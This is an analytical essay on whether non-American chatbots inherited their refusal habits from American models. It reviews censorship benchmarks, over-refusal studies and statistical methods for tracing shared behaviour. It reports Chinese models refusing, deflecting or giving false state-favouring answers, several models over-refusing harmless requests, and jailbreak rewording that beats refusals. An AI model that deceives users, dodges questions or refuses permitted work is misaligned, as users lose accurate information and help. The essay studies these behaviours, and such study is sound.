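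A Chinese model's reluctance to discuss China could also be part of a general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested for this by giving 19 models requests about 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is independent in practice. Ten models complied with these requests almost as often as with requests about harmless political claims, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests about China and 70 percent of the harmless ones. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to censorship, and the rest could be general caution.

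The pattern doesn't hold for every Chinese model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested 46 models with pairs of matching questions, such as one about Tiananmen Square and one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Only a few Chinese models treated the Chinese subjects differently, and none of the leading Western models did. An earlier run with eight questions per condition had suggested that the difference was widespread, but most of the effect disappeared with 32, so small tests of political refusal are evidently unreliable.

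### The same petition in Canada and China

The questions in these studies differ in other ways besides the country they mention, so a model might refuse one for a reason unrelated to the country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided this problem by changing only the place names and the name of the government. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful political activity, each set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Half asked for help organising other people, for example through a petition or a strike, and half for help with research and writing done alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

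The table gives the share of requests that the models explicitly refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels instead.

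Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests involving organising than requests involving criticism. They refused 59.7 percent of requests for help organising people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests for help working alone. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7 percent of requests for help organising it. Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

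The models' boundary is broader than the one in that research. They refused 41.7 percent of requests to criticise a government without involving anyone else. When asked, three of the four models correctly classified 95 percent of such requests as not mobilising anyone. Their developers may have preferred the models to refuse too much, since they could be penalised for a forbidden answer but probably not for an unnecessary refusal.

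The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. Based on the published averages, they refused about two-thirds of requests to organise people against the Chinese government and a little under a quarter of requests to organise in its support. The refusals may have been meant to protect users, since protest organisers in China risk arrest, but Liu and colleagues didn't test why the models refused.

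A Chinese model trained on American answers could therefore have learned some reluctance to help organise protests in China, but not the whole pattern. The American models refused almost no requests for solitary criticism and none set in foreign democracies, while the Chinese models refused 24 percent of the latter. Those extra refusals more likely came from the Chinese developers' own training, perhaps because political caution about China had spread to similar requests about other countries.

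The study counted blocks by Alibaba's external filter as refusals, so some of the 86.1 percent may not come from the models themselves. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign countries fell from 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese, while the effect of asking for help with organising stayed almost the same, at 29 points compared with 27.

### When a model avoids the question without refusing

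Part of the change in Chinese came from deflection, in which a model neither refuses nor gives the requested help. It might recommend an official complaints office or qualify its answer so heavily that the answer is useless. Deflections made up 23 percent of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese but only 2 percent in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the gap between China and foreign countries widened, though it remained smaller than in English.

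When DeepSeek's R1 censors a prompt, it usually gives an official statement instead of refusing. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not flag as harmful. In 97.3 percent of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. R1 explicitly refused in only 2.7 percent of cases, so searching its answers for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all the censorship.

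Some Chinese models also give false information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they evidently knew the facts. Pan and Xu report that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The model could have been deliberately trained to give this answer, or it could have made a confused guess because it had seen little about him.

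Refusals may be giving way to answers that favour the Chinese government's position. In one family of models, evidently Alibaba's Qwen, Frank found that refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while answers moved closer to the government's position. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models. The Chinese tests plausibly explain the change, since they penalise a model for refusing too many questions about China's history and political system. However, Frank used an AI judge to score political slant, and in a related task AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as a person did.

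These answers make it very unlikely that Chinese models inherited their political censorship from American ones. An American model's refusals could teach a student model to say "I can't help with that", but they contain no official statements about Taiwan. The censorship can spread to other developers' models, since a student can learn it from a small number of censored answers.

### Ordinary harms

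*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education and found large differences even on requests that nearly every country would consider harmful, where Chinese models might be expected to resemble American ones most closely. The table gives three of its safety scores: how often a model refused when given 250 requests it should refuse, how well it steered harmful requests towards something constructive, and how well it resisted jailbreaks.

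| Model | Developer's country | Refused | Redirected safely | Resisted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7% | 99.3% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 98.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 97.0% | 99.3% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 94.7% | 97.3% | 43.0% |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
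| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the requests that a model should refuse concerned region-specific norms (the benchmark's term), such as state governance, core values, ethnicity and religion. The rest concerned universal harms, such as invasions of privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The gap between Chinese and American models was 28.9 percentage points larger on the regional norms than on the universal harms (95 percent confidence interval, 18.8 to 38.5 points).

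The Chinese models averaged about 44 points more than the American ones across all the refusal requests. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the gap would be roughly 58 points on regional norms and 30 points on universal harms. Even the 30-point gap is large, and there should be little or no gap if Chinese models had simply copied American thresholds for universal harms.

The researchers, who work at universities and laboratories in China, designed the test around content that matters in Chinese classrooms. They chose which requests a model should refuse, including the universal ones. An American model that openly discusses religion with a pupil might therefore fail the test while doing what its developer intended. Three of them also seem to have worked on InnoSpark, whose safety-trained version ranked first for refusals.

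The American models' low refusal scores don't necessarily mean that they gave dangerous help. GPT-5.4 refused least but scored 100 percent on redirecting harmful requests, so it may often have offered a safe alternative where the test required a refusal. The Chinese models' higher refusal rates didn't come from refusing everything, since every model answered at least 98 percent of the harmless questions that sounded sensitive.

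Doubao is the most interesting case for inheritance because its scores are closer to GPT-5.4's than to any other Chinese model's, even though ByteDance reportedly banned distillation. Either the ban was less effective than reported, or ByteDance and OpenAI independently reached a similar balance of refusing and redirecting.

DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models refused plain requests more often than GPT-5.4 and Claude did but were easier to jailbreak. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with political requests. Rewording succeeded for 74.5 percent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English, while Claude and Gemini were much more resistant. These results could mean that a student model learns to refuse obvious requests without learning its teacher's other safeguards. They also fit a simpler explanation, that these developers tested mainly with plain requests and lists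 of forbidden terms.

Other comparisons show more agreement on ordinary harms. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for the subjects refused by several models, including Meta's Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. All three refused requests about weapons, fraud, self-harm and human trafficking. The DeepSeek version also refused on every Chinese political subject in the comparison, while the two American models refused on none. It also refused some requests about cheating in schoolwork and environmental destruction that the American models accepted.

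Liu and colleagues found no clear evidence that Chinese models as a group are stricter than American ones specifically about harmful political requests. They compared 58 requests for help with things like rigging elections or suppressing opponents with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but randomly assigning the eight models to the two countries would produce a difference at least that large about 24 percent of the time. The difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

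### Which refusals could come from American data?

*R1dacted* contrasts local censorship, such as R1's avoidance of Tiananmen Square, with "global censorship", in which R1 and leading American models all decline a request. A Chinese model could have learned some of the global refusals from examples produced by American models. Inheritance can't readily explain the local refusals, because American models don't produce examples of them.

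Whether a refusal is specific to Chinese models depends on what the prompt asks for as well as its subject. R1dacted examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them, or roughly 960, because many asked for something harmful and only happened to involve China. Treating every refusal of these prompts as Chinese censorship would misclassify hundreds of widely shared refusals.

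A global refusal isn't necessarily inherited, though. The Interim Measures would lead a Chinese developer to train its model to refuse requests for terrorist propaganda, and the developer might do so without any law. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't identify the source of a refusal, even one that models share. The global category therefore sets an upper limit on how many refusals a Chinese model could have inherited from the American models in the comparison. The limit could differ for a student model trained on the answers of older American models, which may have refused other things.

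Measurements inside models suggest that developers can add political refusals separately from safety refusals. Frank extracted one direction for political sensitivity and another for harmful requests, then measured their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions were almost unrelated in models from three developers, with a cosine of about 0.05, but nearly identical in the early layers of a fourth developer's model, at 0.93. The low cosines are what one might expect if a company trained safety refusals on American data and added Chinese political rules later, but a company that wrote all its own training examples could produce the same result.

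Chinese models may use American wording even when they refuse to discuss Chinese political subjects. In the small share of cases where R1 explicitly refused, a typical reply said that it was an AI assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless" responses. R1 used this phrase to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square, a subject that American models discuss freely. The wording may have come from Anthropic, which used the same two words for its 2022 dataset. But the phrase was common in the field by 2025, so its appearance in R1's replies doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on Anthropic's data.

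## What do European, Indian and Gulf models show?

Developers in Europe, India and the Gulf work under laws that differ from both American and Chinese ones. France punishes Holocaust denial, India punishes deliberate insults to religion, and Qatar punishes criticism of its emir, while American law protects all three kinds of speech. If a model from one of these places produced speech that local law bans and refused only what ChatGPT refuses, that would suggest it inherited its refusals. Some of these developers have described their borrowed data in detail, but there are far fewer measurements of what their models refuse.

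### Mistral

Mistral, based in Paris, has published little about how it trains its models to act as assistants. In 2023, it said it had fine-tuned the chat version of its first model, Mistral 7B, on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, but it didn't name them. Many such datasets at the time consisted of ChatGPT's answers, so Mistral may well have trained on some of them.

Mistral largely left its customers to decide what Mixtral 8x7B should refuse. When it released the model in December 2023, it warned developers that the model would follow any instructions unless they added a prompt to restrict it.

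*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tested Mixtral on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from censored tweets in five countries, including France and India. The researchers made the other half by rewriting prompts about Chinese politics for other countries. They also made a neutral version of each prompt, which only asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic. A model refuses fully when it declines outright and partially when it objects but still helps to some extent.

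| Model | Sensitive prompts: full refusal | Sensitive prompts: partial refusal | Neutral versions: full refusal | Neutral versions: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 20.2% | 7.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 10.8% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers think Mixtral's low rate of full refusals is probably due to a lack of explicit safety tuning. This fits Mistral's own warning, but the researchers didn't test it. Partial refusals also complicate the explanation. With those included, Mixtral resisted 41 percent of the sensitive prompts, about the same as Llama 3.3, and 31 percent of the neutral versions, more than any of the other six models in the study.

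Mixtral had evidently learned to object, even if Mistral never intended to teach it to. It may have learned this from ChatGPT's answers in the fine-tuning data, which often combined help with a warning. Web text or Mistral's own examples could have had the same effect.

The evidence on newer Mistral models is less detailed. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, tested Mistral Small 3.1 and 14 other models on sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They counted refusals together with softer responses, such as evasions and heavy disclaimers, and replies that argue against a hateful statement. GPT-4.1 had the lowest share of such answers, at 21 percent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest, at 38 percent, so Mistral Small fell between two American models. Because these rates include more than refusals, they can't be compared with Mixtral's.

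The same two American models were even further apart on statements about sexuality chosen for Germany. Claude held back in 54 percent of its answers and GPT-4.1 in 7 percent. A European model could therefore closely match one of them and differ greatly from the other, even on a subject where Europeans might expect American models to be prudish.

When Zheng and colleagues tested a Mistral model in January 2026, it falsely named Anthropic as its maker. This is weak evidence here because Mixtral came out two years earlier. The false name can't explain Mixtral's refusals, nor can we use those refusals to infer anything about the later model's.

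### Krutrim and Sarvam

Krutrim is an Indian company founded by Bhavish Aggarwal, who also founded the ride-hailing company Ola. Analytics India Magazine reported that, at the launch of Krutrim's first model, Aggarwal said it was "not just a wrapper on some existing API" or a lightly fine-tuned version of someone else's model. In February 2024, users found that the chatbot's replies identified OpenAI as its creator. Benzinga described pictures of replies that identified it as GPT-3.5.

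According to Indian Startup News, Krutrim blamed "data leakage" from an open-source dataset it had used in fine-tuning, and said it had removed the dataset immediately. Few developers accused of copying ChatGPT have said at which stage of training ChatGPT's text got in. If the dataset contained text in which ChatGPT introduced itself, it could easily have contained ChatGPT's refusals too, since some of them began by saying that OpenAI had developed the model.

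One critic, Pratik Desai, who runs an Indian farming chatbot, suggested further preference training or replacing OpenAI's name in the dataset with Krutrim's. Krutrim told him that this was the right approach, Analytics India Magazine reported. If a developer replaced only the name, any refusals written by ChatGPT would stay in the dataset, and the model would learn to decline the same requests under its new name.

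Removing a dataset doesn't undo past training, so Krutrim would have needed to retrain the model or correct its answers in some other way. The false claim came back in 2025, according to Telecom Live's *Ola's Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny*. The removal may not have been enough, or the claim could have come from a second source, such as web pages.

*Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) describes Krutrim's 7-billion-parameter model. The company trained it on two trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on tasks that included handling sensitive topics and identifying itself correctly. Preference training included about 20,000 safety examples. Kallappa and colleagues say this training fitted the model to the values of its Indian users, but they don't say who wrote the examples or whether any were translated from English. The source matters because 20,000 examples would be plenty to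 teach a model refusals.

The report gives no refusal rates for harmful requests. Its closest measurement covers factual questions, which Krutrim's model answered correctly 79 percent of the time and wrongly 7 percent. In the remaining 13 percent or so, the model withheld an answer or gave nothing relevant. Krutrim had trained it to withhold an answer when it couldn't find one in the sources supplied, so these cases reflect missing information rather than a judgment about harm.

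CDO Magazine found that Krutrim's chatbot tended to avoid questions containing keywords related to politicians such as Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. This habit does seem to have originated locally, since ChatGPT's answers are an unlikely source for a rule about Indian politicians' names and an Indian company has obvious reasons to avoid embarrassing either party. The keywords suggest a filter added by the company, but the report is anecdotal, and outsiders may struggle to check it. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reports that Krutrim's later assistant, Kruti, became unavailable on the web and in app stores.

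Sarvam, another Indian developer, has openly built on foreign models. Kallappa and colleagues list its early Hindi model, OpenHathi, among those based on Meta's Llama 2. In 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which started from the base version of Mistral Small 3.1. Base models tend to refuse much less than chat models, so most of Sarvam-M's refusals probably depend on the examples Sarvam used for fine-tuning.

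Sarvam also has access to Indian data. Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes a network of companies and charities that recruits people to record speech in their own dialects, then supplies the transcripts to groups including Sarvam. Such recordings can teach a model how people in Bihar or Kerala speak, but they contain few examples of an assistant deciding whether to help. What Sarvam-M refuses cannot be inferred from the recordings or from its French base model.

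### What the Gulf models learned from

The Gulf's best-known models are Falcon and Jais from Abu Dhabi, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar. Falcon's early chat versions were trained on the outputs of American models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, disclosed in 2023 that about 95 percent of the fine-tuning data for Falcon-7B-Instruct came from three public collections, Baize, GPT4All and GPTeacher. OpenAI's models generated the answers in all three.

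*Fanar 2.0* (2026) notes that the developers of ALLaM-7B and Jais-2-70B trained them from scratch. These models therefore couldn't have started with another model's refusals, but they could still have learned some from their training data.

Fanar's developers have described their data much more fully. *Fanar* (2025) reports that, for the first version, they selected about 2.5 million instructions and conversations from public datasets and translated examples from English into Arabic. They generated nearly a million more with open models from two American companies, Meta and Google, and from Alibaba and Canada's Cohere. They don't say how many examples each model wrote, so the American models' share is unknown.

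American influence on the preference data was stronger. About 200,000 of Fanar's 250,000 preference pairs came from three public datasets, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback and Nectar. Nectar also includes some prompts from HH-RLHF, so questions that American workers wrote for Anthropic could have reached the Qatari model. But most of these pairs concern how helpful or accurate an answer is, so they would have affected refusals less than their number suggests.

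Fanar's developers knew that translated data could introduce foreign customs, so they filtered out examples that conflicted with Arab cultural and religious values. They also noticed that the model used English names and places in Arabic stories, and corrected this with 30,000 new responses. For the second version, they adapted cultural references throughout the translated data while keeping each example's meaning.

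Changing the cultural references in translated safety data can hide an inherited norm without removing it. Suppose that in an English example, John asks for a joke about his Mexican neighbour and the assistant refuses because the joke would rely on a stereotype. An adapted version might have Ahmed ask about his Egyptian neighbour. The refusal would then look as though it were written in Doha, but the threshold for refusing would still come from the English dataset. The norm may also spread without translation, since training on English refusals can affect a model's answers in other languages.

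Fanar's developers also used foreign models to help select answers. They had Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model score candidate answers from 1 to 10 and instructed it to favour responses that suited Arab and Islamic values. In a test on about 700 prompts, Llama's choices matched those of human annotators about 87 percent of the time. But the developers had picked prompts where users disliked Fanar's original answer and Llama had scored it below 7. This would have made agreement more likely, because people and Llama already agreed that one of the two answers was poor. For subtler cultural questions, the developers relied on users' judgments instead.

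### What Fanar's developers added on religion and culture

The local contribution is clearest on religion. Fanar's developers turned material from IslamQ&A into training examples, and experts prepared instructions and preference pairs on disputed Islamic issues. Fanar's annotators, mostly Arabic speakers, numbered between 40 and 250 at different times.

The second version extended this work to family and community values, public conduct, religious traditions, and political and regional sensitivities. The list doesn't include monarchy or sexuality by name. A question about an emir could fall under political sensitivities, and one about a gay couple under family values, but it's unclear from the list whether Fanar should refuse such questions or answer them in a particular way.

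To create examples for these subjects, the developers studied answers that users had flagged, sorted the problems into themes and wrote prompt templates for each theme. Open models then wrote suitable and unsuitable responses, so that preference training could teach Fanar to favour the suitable ones. Some of the unsuitable responses came from Dolphin and WizardLM models whose refusals Eric Hartford had removed. Fanar could therefore learn a Qatari view of what is acceptable from examples in which foreign models had written both the suitable and the unsuitable responses.

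*Fanar 2.0* is inconsistent about its use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It says that closed models had only two limited roles, one of which was GPT-4o's use as a baseline for comparing image generation. But it also lists GPT-4o among the models used to judge and filter synthetic text. GPT-4o's judgments may therefore have influenced the training data even if it wrote none of the responses.

Fanar's developers wanted it to be helpful, harmless and culturally aligned, and they treated unwanted refusals as a fault. Testers who disliked an answer could give "refusal" as the reason, and the developers used disliked answers to build new preference data. If Fanar had inherited refusals that annoyed its Arabic-speaking testers, this process would tend to remove them.

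### How the Gulf models compare

*Fanar 2.0* compares several models on safety tests and on its developers' own test of Arabic cultural alignment. Higher scores are better in every column, so a high over-refusal score means a model wrongly refused less often.

| Model | How it was built | Over-refusal | Safety and alignment | Arabic cultural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | From Google's Gemma 3 base model | 94.7 | 86.5 | 4.32 |
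| Gemma-3-27B | Google's chat version of the same base | 94.6 | 92.8 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | By Meta | 94.0 | 94.1 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | By Alibaba | 94.4 | 87.2 | 3.49 |
| Jais-2-70B | From scratch | 87.6 | 93.6 | 3.30 |
| ALLaM-7B | From scratch | 84.1 | 98.1 | 4.10 |

Fanar doesn't seem to have simply reproduced Gemma's refusals, even though it started from Gemma's base model and also trained on some of Gemma's answers. Its safety score is six points lower than Gemma's and closer to Qwen's. Fanar and Gemma have almost the same over-refusal score, but Qwen and Llama score about the same, so the similarity isn't good evidence of inheritance.

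ALLaM over-refused more than any other model in the table and had the highest safety score. Its Saudi developer may have wanted a stricter model, but the result could also come from ALLaM's small size, or from borrowed safety data that a small model applied too broadly. An earlier Jais model, which its developer adapted from Llama 2, did even worse on over-refusal, at 73.0. Whether a Gulf model was built from scratch or adapted from an American model doesn't reliably predict how often it over-refuses.

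The cultural scores are better evidence that local work changes a model. Fanar scored well above Gemma, although the two share a base model. Fanar's developers designed the test and monitored cultural alignment throughout training, so some of that lead may reflect training towards their own standard. ALLaM's high score is more convincing because its developer didn't design the test. Jais-2 scored about the same as Gemma and Llama, so building a model in the Gulf doesn't guarantee that it will match a Qatari team's view of Arab norms.

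These scores don't show whether two models decline the same requests, and they combine many tests without separate figures for religion, monarchy or sexuality. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) covers topics more relevant to whether models inherit refusal norms. It selects user-flagged prompts about sensitive matters in Arab societies, such as interfaith relations and political conflicts. Its definition of sensitive matters also includes cultural appropriation, an idea more familiar from American debates, so even a test of Arab sensitivities can include a category borrowed from elsewhere.

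Lipphardt and colleagues collected 67 questions and statements specific to Saudi Arabia and 82 specific to India that would suit a direct comparison, but they didn't test any Gulf or Indian models. They also found that an American model's answers can depend on where the user connects from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash held back on more than half of the statements about German politics when the researchers connected from India, compared with about 35 percent from Germany and 29 percent from Brazil. A comparison of Krutrim with Gemini could therefore produce different results in Bengaluru and São Paulo.

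Some refusals in Fanar's public service may not come from the Fanar model itself, because a separate filter based on Google's small Gemma-3-4B model checks everything users send and receive.

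## How can inherited refusals be told apart from independently chosen ones?

Suppose a chatbot from Hangzhou and one from San Francisco both decline to write a phishing email. The Chinese model may have inherited the refusal, either by learning from the American model's answers or because both learned from the same data. Or the two developers may have decided separately that a chatbot shouldn't help fraudsters. Such independent convergence is likely for anything that nearly every country prohibits.

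Models may also refuse similar requests because their developers face the same pressures. Developers who never use each other's data test their models on the same public benchmarks and compete for the same customers. Google's cloud service, for example, offers DeepSeek's models alongside Gemini and Claude, so a British bank can compare all three and reject any that might embarrass it. A Chinese company that wants the contract has a reason to adopt the bank's idea of a suitable refusal. American chatbots may have shaped that idea, but the company would have learned it from a customer rather than from training data.

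### Borrowed customs and copied mistakes

Anthropologists faced a similar problem in 1888. Edward Tylor had collected the marriage customs of about 350 peoples, and he told a meeting in London that some customs occurred together too often to be chance. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of these peoples had arrived at their customs independently. Some might have taken them from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Ten peoples who borrowed a rule from the same neighbour provide closer to one independent case than ten.

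Galton's problem, the anthropologists' term for counting related cases as if they were independent, affects any count of chatbots. If 20 models from ten countries refuse to write a limerick about a nun, but 15 of them trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, the refusals may reflect only six separate judgments (ChatGPT's and those of the other five models). That is weaker evidence of a worldwide taboo than 20 separate judgments would be.

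Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscripts are related by looking for shared mistakes. If two copies of a speech by Cicero have the same correct word, that is weak evidence that they are related, because the word could have reached each scribe from Cicero through a separate line of copies. If both have the same nonsense word, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied the same faulty manuscript. The mistake must be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately. Scribes often skipped a line when two lines began with the same word, so editors give little weight to a shared omission of that kind.

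If two models both decline to help with a bomb, that is weak evidence of inheritance, because their developers could easily have chosen that refusal independently. A shared odd over-refusal, a peculiar stock sentence or an American helpline offered to someone in Jakarta is stronger evidence, because it is less likely to arise independently. Some over-refusals are weak evidence too, since many models with no data in common might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process simply because the word sounds violent.

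### Ninety matches out of a hundred

Overall agreement can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, two models make the same decision on 90 of 100 requests.

| | Model B refuses | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses | 80 | 5 |
| Model A answers | 5 | 10 |

Suppose two models agree on 90 of 100 requests, but 70 of the requests ask for help with serious crimes, which almost every chatbot refuses. Of the other 30, both models refuse ten and both answer another ten, so they agree on 20, or 67 percent. Each model refuses half of the 30, so two unrelated models with the same refusal rates would agree on about 15 by chance. These two agree on only five more than that, and unrelated models would agree on 20 or more about 7 percent of the time.

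Correcting for chance without removing the obvious requests doesn't solve the problem. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each model refuses 85 of the 100 requests, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, and κ is 0.61. This figure is inflated because both models recognise the same 70 crimes, as any competent model would. For the remaining 30 requests, κ is only 0.33.

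The shared-errors rule can also help decide how much a single shared refusal should count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an American model refuses a request, and that a student trained on its answers copies the refusal half the time and otherwise behaves like an unrelated model. If a share f of unrelated models refuse the request, the student refuses it with probability 0.5 + 0.5f. A shared refusal then multiplies the odds of inheritance by (0.5 + 0.5f)/f, which is its weight.

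| Request | Unrelated models that refuse | Chance that the student refuses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb recipe | 98% | 99% | 1.01 |
| How to pick a lock | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| A harmless word puzzle about a spy | 2% | 51% | 25.5 |

On these numbers, it would take about 320 shared refusals of requests like the bomb recipe to provide as much evidence as one shared refusal of the puzzle. The calculation treats every refusal as separate evidence, which overstates the weight of the bomb-recipe refusals, since a model that refuses one such request will probably refuse them all.

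The share of unrelated models that refuse is the hardest figure to obtain. If the comparison models have also learned from ChatGPT, perhaps 30 percent of them would refuse the puzzle instead of 2 percent, and the weight would fall from 25.5 to about 2.2. Galton's problem can therefore hide inheritance as well as exaggerate agreement. Chatbot text has spread so widely since 2022 that there may be no unrelated modern models for comparison.

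### Overlap in over-refusals

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' over-refusals question by question. The researchers generated harmless questions that sound harmful, such as one about the secret ingredients food companies use to make children dependent on chocolate spread, and recorded which of about 1,100 test questions each model refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67 percent of the questions that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77 percent of those that Claude refused. The overlaps for Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-V3 were above 80 percent, which suggests that they mostly refused a subset of what the other models refused.

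Much of this overlap could be chance, so it is weaker evidence of a common source than it looks. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of the questions, so a model that refused questions at random would also share more than half of its refusals with GPT-4.5. The subset pattern could also arise without a common source. If every model refuses questions that sound alarming enough, and Qwen has a higher threshold than GPT-4.5, Qwen's refusals will fall mostly within GPT-4.5's. It would be more revealing if Qwen and one American model both refused a question that stricter models answered, but the published overlaps don't separate such cases.

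The choice of questions may also have made the models look more alike. Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four models from American, Canadian and French companies refused it. The collection therefore leaves out any harmless question that only Chinese models refuse.

Over-refusal rates give some evidence against wholesale copying. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. On one set of borderline but harmless requests, Llama 3 8B refused 11.12 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80 percent, so Qwen shared at most about 7 percent of Llama's over-refusals. Qwen evidently didn't acquire Llama's general caution, though it may still have inherited refusals from ChatGPT or Claude.

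Rates also varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. Al Hasan and Biswas think this shows the influence of each developer's later training. That is plausible, but they had only a few generations of each family, and the difference in over-refusal narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer could also reuse the same borrowed data across generations, which would make an inherited threshold look like the developer's own choice.

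The study found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those about Latino people. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to someone who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Small models trained on HH-RLHF had a similar problem, so refusals like these in a non-American model would be worth tracing because they could come from American data.

### Stock sentences

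In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues collected 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, and 72 percent of them read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." *From Threat to Tool* (2025) counted the opening words of other models' safe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. Qwen often began with "I'm sorry", Llama 3.1 with "I can't", and Mistral with "It's important to note that".

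Qwen's openings were therefore closer to GPT-4o's than Llama's were, although Llama, unlike Qwen, is American. But apologies are too common to show that one model's refusals came from another's. Llama's most frequent sentence, "I can't accommodate that request," would be a better clue because it is an odd way to decline to help with a crime. Llama used it 249 times. If another developer's model used it as often, that model's training data would very probably include text from Llama.

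Some of Mistral's wording may match GPT-4o's. Seventy-two of Mistral's answers began "I'm really sorry that you're", and GPT-4o sometimes opened a refusal by saying it was really sorry to hear that the user felt that way. Crisis counsellors use similar language, so a comparison should check how common the words were on web pages written before ChatGPT. Even a firm match would show only where the wording came from, not where Mistral's threshold for refusing came from.

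### Family trees

The shared-errors rule works better on exam questions than on refusals, because exam questions have right answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions and compared each pair of models only on the questions both got wrong. If a question has ten options, two models that choose wrong answers at random will match one time in nine. Every pair among the 37 models matched more often than chance would predict, and the typical pair was 13 standard deviations above chance. When Bradley grouped the models by their shared mistakes, the Llama models mostly ended up together, and so did Anthropic's.

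On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, but for six of these questions, the answer key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer. Similarly, if ten models refuse a request that a benchmark's author considers harmless, they may have inherited a quirk, or the author may have overlooked a danger.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious limit to the method. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Good models may make the same mistakes because the questions they still get wrong have one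 especially tempting wrong answer. Similarly, two carefully trained chatbots may share over-refusals because training has fixed the easy cases in both and left the same hard ones.

The method can still identify suspicious pairs of models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. By comparison, two closely related Llama models matched on 97 percent.

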